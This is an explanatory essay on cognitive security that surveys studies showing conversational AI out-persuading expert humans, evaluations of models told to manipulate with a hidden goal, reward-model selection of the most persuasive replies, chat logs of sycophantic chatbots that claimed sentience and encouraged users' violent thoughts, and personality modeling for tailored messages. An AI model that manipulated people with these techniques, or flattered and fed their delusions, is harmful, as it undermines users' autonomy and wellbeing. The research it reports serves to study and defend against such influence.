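# Defending minds against superhuman persuasion and direct cognitive attack

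## What a defended mind is and how it can be attacked

Cognitive security is people's ability to keep control over their own beliefs and actions when others try to take it. The term is modeled on computer security, and people who use it think of a mind somewhat like a network, with weak points that an adversary can find and the owner can protect. Advertising and propaganda are far older than the term, but interest has grown because conversational AI now talks with millions of people one at a time and has out-persuaded human experts in controlled trials. Philosophers and people who study future technology have written separately about minds that would run as software, whose beliefs an intruder might change directly, without persuasion.

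### Control, influence and mental autonomy

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, defined cognitive security as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". He expects it to fail in several ways as AI improves. Systems may learn to argue people into arbitrary positions, long conversations may loosen a person's grip on reality, and machines may become good at blackmail or at producing false information that people act on. In one case he cites, scammers used live deepfaked video on a call to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and a finance employee wired them 25.6 million dollars in 15 transactions. Steinhardt stresses that the employee was a typical finance professional, whereas many of the other victims so far have been children, old people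 or people with a mental illness. The case shows that ordinary competence doesn't guarantee safety, but it is much weaker evidence for his forecast that more and more people, possibly everyone, will become vulnerable.

In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Peggy Yin and Julie Heng, who direct a task force on the subject at Stanford, define what needs protecting as the processes by which a person perceives, reasons and judges. They treat a belief as only a snapshot of those processes, comparing the belief to a finished document and the processes to its version history. Their definition is harder to measure than Steinhardt's, since asking people what they believe is much easier than checking how well they weigh evidence. But it covers attacks on judgement, which a list of beliefs would miss and which victims may not notice, because they would need that same judgement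 to notice them.

A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected to the word "control", arguing that people generally have only some influence over their beliefs and actions, as do mentors, peers, advertisers and propaganda. The commenter still thought that people should be able to manage what they expose themselves to, and should know and consent when someone shows them material designed to change their views. But the commenter also thought they should not shut themselves off, because people do each other good by challenging one another's beliefs.

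The objection is valid but limited. People don't choose their first language or the religion they are raised in, and few check for themselves that the Earth orbits the Sun. If cognitive security required a mind to form its opinions without outside influence, nobody would ever have had it, and there would be nothing to defend. Cognitive security therefore needs a standard that a mind can meet while other people constantly influence it.

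Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer the materials for a definition of a defended mind. They ask why people do not feel constantly manipulated, given how many influences act on them. They answer that people can usually notice an influence, understand it and allow for it when they decide, so that it becomes part of how they would explain their choice. They adopt a common philosophical division of autonomy into two conditions, competency and authenticity. Competency requires the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity requires that a person would, on reflection, recognise her values and goals as her own. She must be able in principle to examine her motives and stand by them, but she need not do so each time she makes a decision.

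Mental autonomy, in this sense, means forming and revising beliefs and values through one's own reasoning, in ways one would endorse if one saw how it happened. This depends on how a belief was formed, so even a belief that came entirely from a teacher can qualify. A good outcome does not justify a bad process. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all her life and one day finds it gone. She would be glad, but also confused and suspicious about what had happened to her.

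One weakness of the standard is that someone whose values an attacker has thoroughly changed might approve of the change afterward. It therefore matters whether the earlier or the later self does the endorsing. Using the earlier self as the judge protects against tampering but also counts against honest conversions that the earlier self would have hated. The two selves seldom disagree enough for this to matter in everyday persuasion, but it matters a great deal when someone can rewrite a mind.

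### Rational persuasion, manipulation and direct attack

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, classifies persuasion as one of several ways to influence someone. Coercion uses incentives that the target cannot resist, such as a threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of the target's circumstances. Persuasion is influence that the target could resist, at least in theory, and it divides into rational persuasion and manipulation.

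They define rational persuasion and manipulation for the output of AI systems, but the definitions fit human speakers just as well. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does so by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must also be likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. That last condition excludes vivid charts and well-chosen anecdotes that are unlikely to do such damage. Neither definition requires the speaker to intend anything, so both can apply to language models even though, as Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, researchers disagree about whether a language model can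 have intentions or beliefs.

Rational persuasion can still do harm, because "rational" describes only how the person's mind was changed. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Philosophers have long disputed what distinguishes manipulation from other influence. Susser and colleagues think the key is concealment. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Robert Noggle sets out the main difficulty in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are almost impossible to miss, yet people ordinarily call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone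 who openly tempts or guilts another has tried to manipulate them but failed to hide the attempt. This reply works for a clumsy seducer but poorly for a teenager nagging for a new phone, because nagging succeeds openly, by making refusal tiresome.

If manipulation depends on concealment, exposing it does much to defeat it, but if some manipulation is a form of pressure, a person can know exactly what is going on and give in anyway. Even on the concealment view, Susser and colleagues think a notice alone is not enough, because the target also needs to know who is behind the influence, what methods they are using and why.

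A direct cognitive attack changes a mind by acting on its perception or its physical or digital workings, without giving it reasons. Jones and Bergen describe persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's cognitive or decision-making processes in a way the person can in principle resist. A direct attack makes no such appeal. The closest concept in philosophy is what Noggle calls global manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of someone's mental states by means such as neurological engineering, which writers on free will use as a thought experiment. A direct attack can be much smaller, such as changing one preference and nothing else.

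A baker is deciding whether to sign a five-year contract to buy all her flour from one mill. The mill's agent lays out ten years of prices and shows that a fixed rate would have saved her money in seven of them. He points out the penalty for leaving early and gives her a week to consult a lawyer. She signs. Even if wheat becomes cheap and she loses money, the agent will have persuaded her rationally.

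A less scrupulous agent falsely tells her that the offer ends at midnight, and opens with an absurdly high price so that the real one seems modest. He knows from data he bought that her rent is due on the 28th, so he calls on the 27th, when she is most anxious about cash. All of this is manipulation. She is still weighing considerations, but he has falsified some and timed the rest for when her judgment is worst.

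Now suppose the agent puts a drug in her coffee that dulls her caution. Or suppose, though the technology does not exist, that an implant in her brain makes her feel trust whenever she reads the mill's name. She has received no argument in either case. If she were a mind running on the agent's computer, he could find the part of the program that governs her trust in suppliers and turn it up. Afterwards, she might well give reasons for signing and believe them.

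One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that, before signing, the baker learns everything the agent did. The honest pitch would still work, since he hid nothing. Most of the tricks would stop working, though her worry about the rent is real and would still weigh on her. The implanted trust might not weaken at all, because it never depended on her not knowing where it came from.

Real conversations usually mix these categories. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line between the categories, since a speaker can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. The mill's agent could do this by showing the baker only the seven good years. Techniques are easier to sort into the categories than whole conversations are, which is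 a problem for anyone who wants software to flag manipulation.

### Three points of entry

An attacker can influence a mind through what it is told, including claims, arguments, framings and offers. An attacker can also use light or sound that affects a person apart from any message it carries. A third method is to directly change the matter or code the mind runs on.

These entry points do not match the three kinds of influence one for one. The fake video call at Arup was manipulation through a forged message. It reached the employee through sight and hearing and gave them a false reason to send the money, that the boss wanted it sent. A flash or tone that made the employee drowsy would have been a direct attack through the same senses.

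In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) describes a scheme by K. Melton that helps to explain why the senses deserve separate treatment. Melton places a layer of fast, automatic interpretation between the sense organs and conscious thought, roughly what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. This layer sorts input into threat or safe, familiar or strange, before a person is aware of it, and it can trigger behaviour directly, as when someone ducks a thrown object. Melton holds that most exploits act on this layer, before a person can be sceptical. Readers of Schneier's post urged caution about comparing brains with computers, and one noted that Melton is not a neurologist. The scheme is best read as an illustration. How much an attacker can achieve through this layer is an empirical question, and Noggle thinks that popular accounts of subliminal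 advertising and hypnosis wildly exaggerate their power.

In a biological brain, the first two entry points are open for most of waking life. A person can leave the room or close the book, but cannot understand a sentence without taking it into the mind. Brain tissue is better protected. Drugs, injuries and electrodes all change how people feel and think, but an attacker needs physical access to the body to use them, and they alter mood or alertness far more easily than they install a chosen belief. Much of the protection so far has come from the skull and from ignorance of how brains store beliefs.

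A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated human brain or an artificial one. The term leaves open whether any current AI system is one. Such a mind could be attacked through all three points of entry. Everything it perceived would reach it as data, so whoever controlled the computer could replace its entire surroundings. Its workings would be files that an intruder with access could edit.

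An emulation, or upload, is a hypothetical software copy of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Anders Sandberg's report *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* outlines the steps: scan a brain automatically, decode its circuitry, and generate a runnable simulation whose functions correspond one to one with the original's, along with a real or virtual body. Sandberg called this far outside the capabilities of the time and possibly not feasible even in theory. He also expected dramatic consequences if it ever worked, including that human skills could be copied. An attacker who held someone's emulation could try a thousand pitches on it, resetting it after each failure, and then take the successful one to the original person, who would hear it as ordinary speech and have no memory of the earlier attempts.

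### Why the long run is a different question

Much of the theoretical argument concerns technological maturity, a hypothetical state in which nearly every physically possible technology has been developed. The central quantity is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking is easier or harder than protecting when both sides have equal resources and skill. The balance varies by technology. Encryption favours the defender, who can lengthen a key with almost no effort and multiply the work of anyone trying to guess it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives examples that favour the attacker, such as home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions, and weapons that give whoever strikes first a decisive advantage.

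Today an attacker works from outside, guessing at a person's weaknesses from data and conversation, and the person can wait before deciding or ask a friend. Experiments can measure how well such attacks work. At technological maturity, the attacker may have a model of the target accurate enough to predict her replies, a copy of her to practise on, or the means to edit her mind directly. Skill at seeing through bad arguments would not protect her against editing. The defender may have equal tools, including an adviser as clever as the attacker's and stored copies of herself to check for changes. No present experiment can show who would win, so arguments for either side have to rest on what physics allows and on the resources that attack and defence would need. Even with equal tools, the contest may be uneven. Bostrom's point about striking first may apply especially strongly to minds, because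 a mind that an attacker has already altered may no longer want its old values back.

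## How conversational AI persuades better than expert humans

Conversation is the route into a mind that researchers can measure best today. They ask people what they think, have a machine argue with them, ask again, and compare the change with what a skilled human achieves in the same kind of chat. These experiments give fairly clear results for short text conversations, but the evidence about chatbots that people talk to for months is much weaker.

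### Four experiments against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments, for which they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The paper first appeared in June 2026 under a different title, and the researchers have since added a follow-up survey.

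In the first three experiments, people on the survey platform Prolific rated how far they agreed with a UK policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader for a text chat, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political subject, so comparing against it removes any change that comes from chatting or from answering the same question twice. A persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between that persuader's partners and the control group, after adjusting for starting views.

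The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers instructed to argue with facts and evidence. The models moved people by about 13 points, more than the human persuaders did, even though the humans had a good deal of help.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
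| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament began with 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the most persuasive tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policies everyone would argue about and could win up to £1,000. They could also earn a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their success relative to the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

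Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, reread their old transcripts with a note of how far each had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points and the coached debaters by 4.1, so coaching narrowed the gap somewhat. The table shows a smaller gap of 4.6 points for the uncoached debaters because it pools AI results across three experiments.

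### Why the machine wins

In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words. This let the AI make around 37 checkable claims per conversation. The debaters made about three, judging by the increase the researchers report after coaching.

Persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

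This correlation could have other causes, so the second experiment tested the explanation by slowing the AI down. Some AI persuaders had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much.

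This is strong evidence that the AI's lead comes from how much it can write in the time available. It is weaker evidence that the lead comes from the number of claims, because the restriction changed length, speed and claims together. The slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but did no better than they did. If the number of claims alone determined persuasion, the AI would have won. The debaters may have chosen their few claims better or been good at something nobody measured.

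A long list of claims might persuade because each claim adds a little weight, because a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or because people take its length as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is in it. The data cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters. Persuading people with true claims or a sound argument would be rational persuasion, while relying on them to mistake length for strength would be closer to manipulation.

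Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as true claims were. People who feel well informed after a chat therefore have little reason to trust that feeling.

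### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In an earlier set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied where this ability comes from. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and measured the effect on the same kind of 0-100 scale. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

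Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with the effect growing by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, mattered more at the frontier. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

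They also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points on openly available models. It raised the smallest of them, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations produced no clear gain.

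The researchers also compared the effects of instructing the model to use eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the persuasion literature did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than a point. The number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

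The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An AI fact-checker judged 81% of all claims to be more accurate than not, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share fell from 78% to 62%. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56%. Using the reward model to choose replies also made the open models slightly less accurate.

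These models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it said more false things and persuaded no better. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If that is right, checking facts would make AI persuasion more truthful without making it much weaker, and an attacker who made only true but one-sided claims would be almost as persuasive.

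### From opinions to actions

Conversational AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a chat of about seven minutes. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

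The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Focusing on information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it came last of eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies came first, at 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures, though they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link. Changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

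The fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders compared AI with professional fundraisers at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. After a chat with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The researchers had told the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves. The sums are tiny, and most people already approve of giving a few pence to a well-known children's charity.

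Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined manipulation as well as belief and behaviour. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

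The results depended heavily on the subject. In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among those whose preferred fund was not the one being promoted, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. Participants could also stake a real bonus on their choice, and 62% of those who had talked to that model did so, compared with 52% of the card readers. On public policy, both versions of the model roughly doubled the odds of someone changing sides. On health supplements, the model with manipulative instructions changed people's minds only modestly more often than the cards, and the other version did no better than the cards. In the policy and health tasks, the researchers found no clear effect on whether people would give up part of their bonus.

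When explicitly instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies in the policy chats, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. Yet in most comparisons, the two versions changed minds about equally often. People tended to change their minds less in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues warn against treating the rate of manipulative techniques as a measure of their success. These results fit the finding that much of the persuasive effect comes from the volume of information. Software trained to spot guilt trips and scare tactics could therefore miss much of what persuades people. The study had no human persuaders, and its comparison group read cards instead of talking to an honest chatbot, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from conversation.

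### Slowing the machine down as a defence

If AI persuades better than humans because it produces more text, a messaging platform could limit the length of a chatbot's replies and make it pause before each one. The slowed-down condition is the best evidence that this might help, since it removed the AI's entire lead over the strongest human persuaders.

The slowed AI still changed people's views about as much as a coached champion debater did, and roughly twice as much as a random member of the public. Few people ever spend a quarter of an hour with a champion debater, but a chatbot could hold a million such conversations at once, each at a human pace. Slowing chatbots would bring the persuasiveness of each conversation back within the human range but do little about the total amount of persuasion.

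The experiment also leaves open how to design such a limit. It changed length and speed together, so it does not show whether limiting either one alone would be enough. It limited messages only within one conversation, but three slow conversations of 12 claims each would contain about as many claims as one fast one, and their effects might well add up.

A rule for large AI companies would not bind someone running a small open model on their own computer, and the 2025 experiments show how persuasive such a model can become with some extra training. A limit would be harder to evade if the messaging app or the reader's own software enforced it. But it would slow down chatbots explaining a tax form or a diagnosis, where people want long, quick and detailed answers. The limit makes most sense for software that is clearly arguing for something, such as a political campaign's chatbot.

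A limit might protect people's opinions better than their behaviour. The donation trial did not test a slowed-down AI, and in the petition experiments, giving people a lot of information was the least effective way to get them to act. A persuader who wants a signature or a payment may not need many words.

### Long relationships with chatbots

Most chats in these trials lasted less than 15 minutes, but some people talk with the same chatbot for months, tell it their secrets and come to regard it as a friend or partner. A few of them have reportedly developed delusions, which journalists have called "AI psychosis".

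*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. The researchers used another AI model to do most of the labelling. They found signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

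These records are disturbing but are much weaker evidence than the trials. Participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, and many came from a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. So the logs cannot show how often this happens, or whether these people would have become deluded anyway. The link between affection and long conversations could also run in either direction, since people already attached to a chatbot presumably talk to it for longer.

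*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how delusional spiraling might happen. The user in the model updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, yet a flattering chatbot can still make this user increasingly confident in a false belief. Making the chatbot stick to facts reduces the problem but does not remove it, which is plausible because a selective choice of true facts can mislead. The model shows that this mechanism is possible, but it does not show that the mechanism explains the real cases, of which the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people harmed by AI, had documented almost 300.

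*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots by having them continue real conversations from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed many of the behaviors that researchers associate with these spirals. The test measures what chatbots write, not how it affects the people reading it.

Even if chatbots do cause some of these delusions, that would not show that anyone could use them to instill a belief of their choosing. In most of the reported cases, the chatbot seems to have amplified the user's own ideas, whereas an attacker would need it to introduce the idea. Some evidence also suggests that influence can weaken with repetition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5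 Sonnet got people to accept its wrong answers 46% of the time, against 35% for human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. But its influence declined during the quiz as people found out that it was unreliable, while the human persuaders' influence did not. A chatbot companion that is pleasant and usually right might keep its influence for much longer, which a quiz cannot test.

### In what sense this is superhuman

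There is strong evidence that AI persuades better than expert humans in text chats with strangers about public policy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each individual human was in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues.

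The comparison still leaves out many of the people one might most want to include, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, as well as friends, doctors and anyone else the listener already trusts. Persuasion in person or by voice may work differently. The result also depends on the model and the format. In Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues' *This House Debates AI* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won just 51.2% of 100 formal debates against experienced debaters, as judged by people who read them afterwards. The model scored higher than the humans on qualities like clarity and confidence but about the same on most measures of substance.

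When the AI in these experiments had to write as slowly and briefly as a human debater, it was only as persuasive as one, which doesn't suggest that it understands people in ways humans cannot. The hypothetical attacker at technological maturity, who could predict a target's reactions in detail, would keep its advantage even under a word limit.

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large for a single conversation, but far from the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Responses also vary widely between people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study that asked people for their views after every message. Of the 84 people whose views were traced, 44 hardly moved, and the other 40 shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. Participants in nearly all of this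 research were also paid to take part. Outside a survey, most people would not spend fifteen minutes arguing with a machine about policy, and a persuader who cannot hold their attention cannot use any of these advantages.

Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later. But the fading offers little protection when a decision is hard to reverse, since the mill's agent needs the baker to agree with him only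 until she has signed.

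## Modelling a person and tailoring the message

In the trials against expert persuaders, the AI won mainly by writing more than a human could in the same time, which requires no knowledge of the listener. An attacker who knows the listener well might do even better by choosing the message most likely to work on her. The attacker would collect data on her behaviour, infer her traits from it, predict how much each message would influence her, send the most effective one, and use her reaction to improve the next prediction. The mill's agent did some of this when he bought data on the baker's rent and called the day before it was due.

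A failure at any step can make the other steps useless. For example, an accurate personality profile doesn't help a persuader if personality has little to do with which message works.

### Inferring traits

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually measure these with a questionnaire. Researchers can also train a program to predict the scores from the digital traces of people who have filled in the questionnaire, then apply it to people who haven't. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists traces that such programs have used, including Facebook likes, social media posts, profile pictures, credit card spending and smartphone sensor data. Programs that use Facebook status updates predict openness and extraversion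 more accurately than conscientiousness and agreeableness.

A language model doesn't need this special training, because it can apply its general knowledge to whatever a person has written or said. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can guess that they have no boss.

### Simulating a particular person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of how well language models can imitate particular people. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model some of this material about one person and told it to answer new questions as that person would.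 The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

People don't always agree with themselves, so the researchers asked the same questions again two weeks later and used the participants' own consistency as a benchmark. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches with the person's real answer |
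|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing facts such as a person's age, gender, race and politics made predictions only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Interviews helped much more. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text covered about 25 minutes of interview, and many people have probably told a chatbot that much about themselves.

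When the model had both the interviews and the surveys, its estimates of people's Big Five scores also correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the questionnaire themselves. With demographics alone, the correlation was still 0.73, but the average error was no smaller than if the model had given everyone the average score.

The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in economic games, where participants decided how much money to share with others or trust them with. None of the simulations predicted people's real choices better than the average choice did. Interviews and surveys did not help, and the simulated people behaved too much like people rationally maximizing their earnings.

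The five experiments bear most directly on persuasion, because they tested how people react when something in their situation changes. The simulations ranked the experiments by size of effect almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.92, though across only five experiments). But even with the richest data, they typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of about five. An attacker who rehearsed on such copies would overestimate how easily the real people could be persuaded. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes a similar case in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but personalisation made no significant difference with real people.

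Park and colleagues compared average effects across the whole group. They did not test whether a person's simulation can predict which of two messages would move that person more, and a persuader needs that prediction to tailor messages.

### How much tailoring can add

Suppose a persuader has several messages, each of which would shift each person's view by some amount. The gain from tailoring is the average shift when everyone gets the message that works best on them, minus the average shift when everyone gets the single message that works best overall. If s(i, m) is the shift that message m causes in person i, then

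gain = average over i of [largest s(i, m) for that person] − largest over m of [average of s(i, m) across people].

Imagine that half of the people are type 1 and half are type 2, and that the persuader has two messages.

| | Shift in type 1 | Shift in type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A for everyone | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Message B for everyone | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| The better message for each type | 8 | 6 | 7 |

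The best single message is A, with an average shift of 5 points. Perfect tailoring gives 7, a gain of 2. But the persuader has to guess each person's type. If it guesses right with probability p, people of type 1 shift by 8p + 2(1 − p) on average and people of type 2 by 6p + 2(1 − p). These average 2 + 5p, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.6. Guessing by coin toss gives 4.5, which is worse than sending A to everyone. Guessing right 80% of the time gives 6, half of the possible gain.

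Tailoring helps only if people differ in which message works best on them. If type 2 people were just harder to persuade, so that A shifted type 1 people by 8 points and type 2 people by 4, while B shifted them by 6 and 3, then A would be best for everyone and a perfect model of each person would add nothing. Matz and colleagues similarly suggest that their ads for agreeable people failed because agreeable people may respond more to every kind of persuasion.

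### Trials of tailored messages

Experiments on tailoring have produced conflicting results. In seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT or the earlier model GPT-3 write messages for particular kinds of people. For example, they prompted the model to write an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and extraverts tended to prefer it to an ad written for reserved people. Of the 33 such effects they tested, with messages about phones, trainers, exercise and climate policy, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

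In their last study, they compared tailored ads with generic ones. They already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote an ad for each person's most distinctive trait. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Tailored ads for trainers had no clear effect. In an earlier study, where each person saw only one ad per product, matched ads got better ratings but made no detectable difference to what people said they would pay. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, similarly found that people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness.

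Personalisation had less effect in studies that measured changes in political views. In Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4 used each participant's demographic details to write them a message on a political issue. The messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than messages written without those details. Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages and that demographics are a poor substitute for psychology. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but rejected the second, because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political views and are the data real campaigns have. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found that customised messages were not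 clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. Personalisation made no detectable difference in a trial of wardens, which are AI models that watch a conversation and warn the user of manipulation.

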